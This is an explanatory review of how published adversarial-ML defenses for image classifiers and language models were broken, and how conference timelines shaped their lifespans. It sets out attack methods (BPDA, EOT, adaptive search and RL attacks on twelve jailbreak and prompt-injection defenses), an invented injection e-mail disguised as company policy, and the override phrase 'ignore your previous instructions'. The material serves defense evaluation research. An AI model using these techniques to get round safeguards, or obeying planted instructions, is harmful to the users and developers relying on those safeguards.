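# How conference timelines and review norms shape the lifespan of published AI defenses

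## What a defense claims and what counts as breaking it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, or a researcher alters a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice and an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers have published many defenses, which are methods meant to make a model behave correctly on inputs an attacker has chosen. A break is a public demonstration that a defense fails under the conditions in which its authors said it would work.

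NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that the field has a history of publishing defenses tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then defeat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Measuring how quickly defenses fail, and whether conferences and peer review affect this, first requires defining what a defense claims and when that claim has failed.

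### Image classifiers

Take a classifier f, an image x and its correct class y. An adversarial example is a slightly changed image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ (the perturbation) is the list of changes to the pixels, ‖δ‖ is their size, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖ is the biggest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical ℓ∞ limit is ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class.

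Attackers usually find δ with gradients. The attacker computes how the model's error L would change if each pixel changed a little, moves the pixels a small step in the direction g that raises the error fastest, pulls the result back inside the ε limit, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α·g), where α is the step size and Proj does the pulling back.

Projected gradient descent uses a model's gradients to search for a perturbation δ that makes the model err. The search fails if the gradients are useless, and a defense can make them useless without removing any adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. An attacker who notices gradient masking can search for δ another way.

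The defender claims that the classifier labels x + δ correctly for every permitted δ. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most such defenses by method: some train the model on adversarial examples, some add a second classifier to detect and reject them, and some "purify" the image to remove δ before classification. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, this would be the share it classifies correctly for every permitted δ. Checking every δ is infeasible for most networks, so papers report accuracy against the attacks that were tried, and the true figure can only be equal or lower.

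Reporting each attack's results separately can make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. The model has 50% accuracy against each attack, but 0% against an attacker who picks the better attack for each image. Carlini and colleagues tell authors to report this per-image figure.

### Language models

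Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought two newer problems. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user of a model gets it to produce output that its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. NIST traces the second problem to the fact that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text that should only be summarized can act as a command. (NIST calls this the *indirect* kind, and also has a *direct* kind in which the user is the attacker. Papers on defenses mostly use the bare term for the planted instructions.)

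A jailbreak defense is supposed to make the model refuse harmful requests however the user words them. With a prompt-injection defense, the model should continue the user's task and ignore any task planted by an attacker. Papers score both kinds of defense by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

This number is harder to determine than robust accuracy. There is normally no ε, because the attacker may write any text. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and papers often leave that to another model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that these automatic graders are open to the same kind of manipulation as the models they grade, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

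### Robust against whom

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker is after, knows, can change and can spend. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, because without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. (An attacker with no limits could replace the photograph.)

Papers differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals and the defense's design, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores for each possible output or only the final answer. Assuming white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a convention cryptographers have kept since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy has the design and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept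 a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness on every run meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since the attacker can find it by subtraction.

How much computation an attacker may use is more contentious. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reject artificial limits on it. If an attack takes one second on one defense and ten on another, they say, the second defense is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues allow an exception for defenses that rest on computational hardness, as encryption does, but not for ones that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day. An operator who mostly faces lazy attackers might reasonably disagree and pay for any defense that makes attacks more work. But a paper proposing a defense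 for that purpose should claim only that it makes attacks more work, not that it is robust.

A complete claim is short. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defense that claims 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone with the code can try to disprove such a claim.

### One success against any number of failures

A defense claims to resist every attack its threat model permits. One working attack therefore refutes the claim, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

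Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure that an attacker could find. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent draws from one fixed pool, the result would put the success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the next attacker has no reason to draw from that pool, so the result is strong evidence for the filter but not proof that it is secure.

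Some image classifiers have proofs that no perturbation δ below a certain size changes the answer. These proofs cover only the particular images checked, and in 2019 the guaranteed sizes were small compared with what the best unproven defenses appeared to withstand. NIST observes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the strongest kind found in cryptography.

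Everyone else has to rely on failed attacks, which are stronger evidence the more effort went into them. A static attack set is a fixed collection of existing attack inputs that others reuse to test new defenses. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must start after the defense is completely specified, and must start again if it changes.

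In an invented example, an AI assistant reads a company's e-mail and can forward documents. Its developers add a filter that deletes any sentence containing stock phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". They test it on 200 malicious e-mails collected from older papers, each of which tries to get a private file forwarded. The filter reduces the number that succeed from 120 (60%) to 4 (2%).

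An attacker reads the paper. She keeps the same 200 goals but replaces the stock phrases with requests that look like office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires a copy of the contract to be sent to the archive address before any reply. When one wording fails, she tries another, up to ten per goal. She succeeds on 170 of the 200 goals, or 85%.

The defense was the same in both tests. The 2% figure correctly measures how the filter does against people who resend old e-mails, but its security depends on how often someone who knows about it can get past it. That figure is at least 85%, since an eleventh wording might work on some of the remaining 30. The increase from 60% without the filter to 85% with it doesn't mean that the filter made matters worse, because the attacker worked harder the second time. To find out how much the filter helps against her, the developers would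 have to run the same attack on the unfiltered assistant. If that also succeeds 85% of the time, the filter gave no protection against her.

In practice, the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates varies with the attacker's effort. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static and strongest adaptive attacks on each of several defenses. On one small open model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones; on another, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Those adaptive attackers saw only the outcomes of their attempts. Nasr and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning and several hundred human participants, achieved success rates above 90% against most of twelve defenses, the majority of which had first reported rates near zero.

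The word "adaptive" in a paper is little evidence by itself that a defense was tested well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all the original papers had tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. Often those papers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reflects the field's expectations when it describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models, but a year earlier Nasr and colleagues had found that most papers on language-model defenses did not do it.

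### Full breaks, partial breaks and narrowed claims

A full break lowers the defended model's accuracy under attack to what it would be without the defense, which need not be zero. Athalye and colleagues attacked one defense that was combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and cut its accuracy from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% on the same test, so this was a full break, and adding the defense had made the model weaker.

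A partial break leaves a defense with some of its claimed benefit. The same paper's attack on another defense succeeded only 45% of the time. A break can also be partial because it defeats only one version of a defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reduced the detection rate of the defense's baseline version to 0%, and the defense's creators then amended it before presenting it.

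A claim can also become narrower without anyone refuting it. If authors claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5 and someone fools the model with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, Carlini and colleagues count that as useful research but not as a break, because the authors never claimed to resist such changes. The defense may still be much less useful than readers assumed. In other cases, authors concede that a white-box attack works but suggest that the method may still hold against an attacker who knows less. Counting narrowed claims as breaks gives the field a worse record from the same papers.

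### When the clock starts

Most defenses reach the public through conferences, and the large machine-learning conferences follow a similar process. At NeurIPS, one of the biggest, authors upload an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. Reviewers, who are also researchers and often have their own submissions in the same round, assess it without being told who wrote it. The authors then respond to the reviews in writing. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), they may report new results at this point but may not revise the paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. The reviewers then confer with an area chair, who oversees a group of papers and settles the decision with a more senior colleague. In 2026 the process ran from 6 May to 24 September, with the conference in December, according to NeurIPS's *2026 Meeting Dates*. Authors may post a preprint (an unreviewed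 public copy) without waiting for this process.

A defense's lifespan can be counted from its preprint, submission deadline, acceptance or conference presentation. It ends at the first public break, though people can argue about when that happened. The honeypot defense shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) posted the preprint of *Gotta Catch 'Em All* in April 2019 and presented the paper at a security conference in November 2020. Carlini's partial break appeared in September 2020, seventeen months after the preprint and two months before the conference.

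If the partial break does not count, because it worked only against the baseline version, the defense lasted until June 2021, when *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported adversarial examples that evaded the detector. The defense's authors confirmed this. Its lifespan is then twenty-six months from the preprint or seven from the conference.

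None of these figures shows when the defense stopped working, because the baseline version was as weak in April 2019 as in September 2020. In between, readers gained a public reason to doubt it. Lifespan here means the time readers had no such reason, so it runs from the paper's first public appearance to the first public break unless another start is given. Counting from acceptance instead measures how long a conference's approval stood before somebody contradicted it.

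## Image-classifier defenses and their breaks, 2016 to 2024

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation retrains a classifier so that small changes to an image barely move its output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They posted the paper in November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, in the week of 22 May 2016.

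The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns a raw score for each class into a probability. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before this step makes the probabilities more even:

F(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T), where Z(x) is the list of scores.

The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities instead of the labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 to classify new images.

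Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the trained network. Distillation reduced the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They attributed the gains to smaller gradients, which distillation could shrink by a factor of 10³⁰, but gradient masking also produces tiny gradients.

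Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, in July 2016. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, and they measured the average total size of the scores at 482, against 5.8 without distillation. The attack that Papernot and colleagues had used picked pixels by their effect on the raw scores. It treated a change from −100 to −90, which leaves that class's probability at practically zero, the same as a change of 10 that decides the answer. Distillation made this flaw much worse by enlarging the scores.

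Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. With two other small changes, their attack made a distilled network output the class they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation offered any protection.

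A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, one each for the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and the number of pixels changed. All three succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also built adversarial examples on an undefended network and chose ones it misclassified with high confidence. These fooled the distilled network too, so an attacker did not need its gradients.

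### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly proved so difficult, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose any. They posted their results in May 2017 and presented them at a workshop on 3 November. The seven papers were then at most about a year old.

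Each detector faced up to three attackers: one who didn't know it existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it had been trained but didn't have the trained detector itself. Six of the ten methods did much worse than believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

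Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class digit classifier and trained it to assign attacked images to that class. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to detect such images. When an attacker unaware of the detectors used the strongest attack then published, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the adversarial examples, respectively. Carlini and Wagner then attacked each classifier and detector together, treating the pair as a single classifier with an extra class to avoid. This attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change it needed rose from 2.05 on the undefended network to 2.26 with the first detector and 2.31 with the second.

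The combined attack had to be built carefully because the attacker needs one number that measures progress towards fooling both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often made a defense look much stronger than it was. Authors who use that choice in an adaptive attack on their own defense can easily mistake the attack's failure for evidence that the defense works.

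### The ICLR 2018 papers

In the next study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs, by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues, and one by Tramèr and colleagues that claimed only black-box security.

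Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, always within the limits each paper had set. One of the nine is a doubtful case, because Ma and colleagues had proposed a statistic that tends to differ between normal and adversarial images and said they did not intend it as a defense. Athalye and colleagues tested it as a detector anyway, and it classified 97% of their adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Leaving it out gives five complete breaks and one partial break among eight papers, only a slightly lower share.

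The study's failure rate is more informative than a count of breaks that attackers chose to publish, because the study covered a whole category of defenses, though only at one conference in one year.

ICLR scheduled its decision notifications for 29 January 2018. Athalye and colleagues posted their preprint three days later, on 1 February. The conference did not open until 30 April, so six of the accepted defense papers were presented there after their main claims had been refuted.

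The attacks appeared three days after the conference accepted the defenses, but they took longer than that to develop, since ICLR makes submissions public during review. The defenses lasted 97 days from the submission deadline of 27 October 2017.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

An attacker computes a gradient by working backwards through the network and multiplying together the effect of each step on the next, so one bad step can spoil the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found three ways defenses caused this, and a remedy for each.

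**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no useful slope. For example, thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh digit. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an ordinary gradient attack can't use it to tell which way to change the pixel.

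The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forwards through the real defense, so that the output is exact, but on the way back replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding with l levels, Athalye and colleagues replaced the k-th digit with

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which stays at zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it points in roughly the right direction. Where a defense merely cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the attacker can use an even simpler substitute and pretend on the way back that the cleaning step did nothing.

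Buckman and colleagues had built their own attack for the encoded images. Athalye and colleagues report that the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against that attack at ε = 0.031, and 80% when combined with adversarial training. They reproduced the 80% figure. Using BPDA, they then reduced the accuracy of the encoding alone to 1% at half that ε and 0% at the full value. The combined version, already mentioned as a full break, fell to 30% because it had been trained against the weaker attack.

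In the original results, adversarial examples transferred from a different model cut the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, while a direct white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it, so the white-box attack was probably broken.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice learns how to beat that choice, and the next run makes another. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many random choices t:

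∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

Xie and colleagues' defense randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros. The strongest attack they tested against it used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed attacking over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did so with expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Dhillon and colleagues' defense randomly switched off parts of the network. Averaging just ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

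Some defenses are both non-differentiable and randomized. Guo and colleagues rebuilt images from random patches of clean images, or dropped random pixels and filled them in, and reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest versions. Combining BPDA and EOT reduced this to 0%.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long calculation on each image before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of hundreds of slopes, which is too small or too large to use. The attacker can avoid this by changing variables. If the defense replaces x with the nearest image g(x) from a set of realistic images, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged, and searches over z. The long calculation then drops out of the gradient.

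In practice, this remedy worked less cleanly than the other two. Samangouei and colleagues' Defense-GAN uses a network trained to generate realistic digits, and replaces each input with the closest digit that the network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the network's own outputs, which would defeat the defense if its search for the closest digit were perfect. The actual search is imperfect and slightly alters even those images, which made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. This was the study's only partial break, in part because of the imperfect search. BPDA was more effective against PixelDefend, a similar method by Song and colleagues, cutting its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

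### Thirteen defenses with better tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The 2020 defenses still held up less well than expected given this increase, which suggests that weak testing was not the only problem.

The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in February 2020 came from ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. Ten of the papers had included some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr's team wrote to all thirteen author teams before publishing. Twelve confirmed the results, and one did not reply.

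Some of the results on CIFAR-10 are directly comparable. All the figures are accuracy under attack.

| Defense | Authors' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
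| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

ε is about 0.031 unless shown otherwise. The model scored 43.9% with mixup inference and 42.5% without it, so nearly all of its robustness came from adversarial training.

The attackers chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, and skipped papers they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. Their success against all thirteen therefore doesn't show what share of accepted defenses fail. They did publish every case they selected, so they left out no defense that withstood their attacks.

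The mistakes were often mundane. Pang and colleagues trained several networks to disagree with one another, hoping that no single perturbation would fool them all, and tested this ensemble with a long list of attacks. Several were close variants of projected gradient descent that ran for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and a few repeats reduced accuracy to 0%.

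Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools for testing all thirteen defenses properly already existed, and that the fault lay in how researchers used them. The difficulty of the problem can explain why the ensemble defense was weak, but not why the paper proposing it reported an attack that had stopped after ten steps.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is better evidence for the view that the problem is simply hard. Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class, kept the design simple, and wrote an adaptive attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues thought that they "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to survive. The flaw was in the attack's objective, and a reviewer would have had to read the attack very closely to notice it. To get past the version that pairs the detectors with an ordinary classifier, an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class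 that the classifier names. The original attack kept switching to whichever wrong-class detector was scoring highest. Aiming at one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% on that version, and from 55% to 37% on the other.

The dates vary more than in 2018. ICLR 2020 had accepted five of the thirteen papers in December 2019, and their breaks came two months later, two months before the conference opened in late April. The oldest paper, on a defense using Fourier transforms, had been at NeurIPS in December 2018, fourteen months before its break. At least one of the defenses had been broken before. Roth and colleagues presented *The Odds are Odd*, a detector based on how an image's scores change when noise is added, at ICML in June 2019, and Hosseini and colleagues posted an attack on it that July that was very similar to the 2020 one.

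### Sabre

Eight years after defensive distillation, IEEE S&P accepted Sabre, a defense that filters an image before classifying it. Carlini (2024) published a break of Sabre on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, along with a blog post titled *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

Carlini argues that readers could have rejected Sabre's results without running any code. Sabre reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker allowed to change each by 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid gray square. A classifier must give all these squares the same answer, so with ten classes no defense can be right more than about 10% of the time. In one test, Sabre also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without any attack, and attributed the difference to its filter removing noise from the images. Carlini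 points out that leaving the images unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the one Sabre used.

Earlier defenses had made this kind of mistake too. The paper on the error-correcting-code defense in the 2020 study reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on a ten-class problem, and presented the same graph as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. In a more extreme case, a defense paper at IEEE S&P 2023 reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other.

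Sabre's original evaluation used BPDA, the remedy from 2018, but applied it to a filtering step that did not need it, which replaced a usable gradient with a rough approximation. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line of code, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

The authors replied that their released code was incomplete, and sent a version with an extra step, not described in the paper, that rounds pixel values. Rounding does shatter gradients, so this time BPDA was needed, but the evaluation lacked it. Carlini added it, again in one line, and broke the new version. In late May the authors supplied a third version with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke that by disabling a single line.

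Sabre's lifespan is hard to assign because it is unclear which version to time. The claim for the version in the paper was refuted two weeks before the paper was presented. Carlini had sent the authors his second attack six weeks before posting it, so they knew of the problem by late March.

Carlini writes that he has broken more than 30 published defenses. He doesn't say how many others he tried and failed to break, so his count doesn't give a failure rate.

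### What survived

Two of the nine ICLR 2018 papers kept their claims. The more important is by Madry and colleagues, who turned adversarial training into a two-part problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the error L on a training image. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the error on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images, updates the weights and repeats. The defense does not hide the gradient, so attackers can use it freely.

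Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which did not contradict the original claim. Carlini (2018) wrote in his slides for a talk on the study: "We were not able to break it at all". He also recommended it, along with the partly broken Defense-GAN, to anyone looking for a challenge.

The other surviving defense was a variant by Na and colleagues, who claimed only 16% accuracy for it at ε = 0.015, where Madry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. Na and colleagues had run a strong attack on their own defense and reported the poor result. A claim this low is easier to meet, and it held up better than several claims of 50% or more.

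Adversarial training has since become the standard baseline for other defenses, and many have failed to beat it. Adding thermometer encoding to it made it worse in 2018. In the 2020 study, adding k-Winners Take All to an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy under attack to almost zero, and adding ME-Net reduced it from over 40% to 32%. Tramèr and colleagues give the same explanation as for thermometer encoding, that a network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them. The Sabre paper still used adversarial training as its comparison in 2024.

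Adversarial training is still only a partial defense. The network classifies 47% of images correctly under attack, while the same type of network gets about 95% right after ordinary training when nobody is attacking. Athalye and colleagues also note that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds.

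Some of the broken defenses were still partly useful. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained on such reconstructions kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without the reconstruction step, while an ordinary network would have had zero. The test did not include the two ICLR 2018 papers with proofs.

### Dates and lifespans

The table includes the honeypot detector for comparison. Where a group of papers has several dates, it gives the range.

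| Defense | First public | Conference | First public break | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | IEEE S&P, May 2016 | July 2016 | 8 months; 2 months from the conference |
| Ten detectors | 2016 to 2017 | Various | May 2017 | At most about a year |
| Six ICLR 2018 papers, broken completely | By the 27 October 2017 deadline | Decisions 29 January 2018 | 1 February 2018 | 97 days from the deadline; 3 days from acceptance |
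| Defense-GAN | By the same deadline | Same | 1 February 2018 (partial) | Same, if a partial break counts |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 2017 | Same | None in these studies | Claim still standing |
| Honeypot detector | April 2019 | November 2020 | September 2020 (partial); June 2021 | 17 or 26 months |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 2019 | ICML, June 2019 | July 2019 | 1 month from the conference |
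| The other twelve defenses in the 2020 study | 2018 to 2019 | NeurIPS 2018 to ICLR 2020 | By February 2020 | From 14 months after the conference to 2 months before it |
| Sabre | By March 2024 | IEEE S&P, May 2024 | 6 May 2024 | At least 6 weeks; broken 2 weeks before the conference |

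## Language-model defenses and their breaks, 2023 to 2026

Gradients make image classifiers fairly easy to attack, but they help much less with text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps to find a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that makes the model comply. Nasr and colleagues describe such automated attacks as slow, computationally demanding and regularly less effective than skilled people. Researchers proposing a new defense could therefore run the standard attacks and report an attack success rate near zero.

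In October 2025, while reviewers were assessing papers for ICLR 2026, Nasr and colleagues reported that they had attacked twelve of these defenses much harder and broken all of them, fully or substantially. The fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, so their results, like those for the thirteen image-era defenses of 2020, don't show what share of all published defenses would fail.

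### The twelve defenses

Prompting defenses change only the text the model reads. Spotlighting adds special markers so the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, in case the model is no longer following it. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) searches for a system prompt that makes the model resist a collection of known jailbreaks.

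Some defenses train the model to resist attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on examples of prompt injections so that it learns to ignore them. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks by training the model to disrupt its own internal representations when they lead towards harmful output.

Filtering defenses put a separate detector before or after the model. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial service from Google. (Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters too, but were not among the twelve.)

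The last two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted instructions.

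### How the attackers worked

In every attack, Nasr and colleagues repeatedly proposed text, scored how well it worked, and revised the best attempts. They had four ways of running this loop and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defense.

The researchers used gradients only against RPO. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they gave a language model the methods section of the defense's paper and let it make five attempts in a row, showing it the defended system's answer and a score after each one. The model had 32 such sessions per example, and training then made its more successful behavior more likely. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts so far, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

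The fourth method was a public contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work with simulated e-mail, chat and calendar tools. Each challenge paired a user task with an attacker task, and participants wrote text the agent would come across while working. They could watch its reasoning and actions as it ran. The organizers paid extra for the shortest successful text, which encouraged participants to continue after their first success. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't say that a defense might be present, so participants knew less than the adaptive attacker a defense is supposed to withstand.

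The table gives attack success rates. A dash means that the study has no comparable earlier figure.

| Defense | Type | Earlier figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Near 0% | 100% |
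| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filtering | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Near 0% | Evaded in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | – | 76%, or 95% by an attacker who knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across defenses. They used each original paper's test where they could, and the tests differ greatly. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, while for MetaSecAlign, the attacker had to make an agent carry out an action.

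### What the defenses added

Eight of the twelve defenses were tested with the same search attack on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so they can be compared more fairly. Seven of these eight can be added to any model. The table shows the results for two models, along with the share of ordinary user tasks that the first model completed.

| Defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed (Gemini-2.5 Pro) |
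|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

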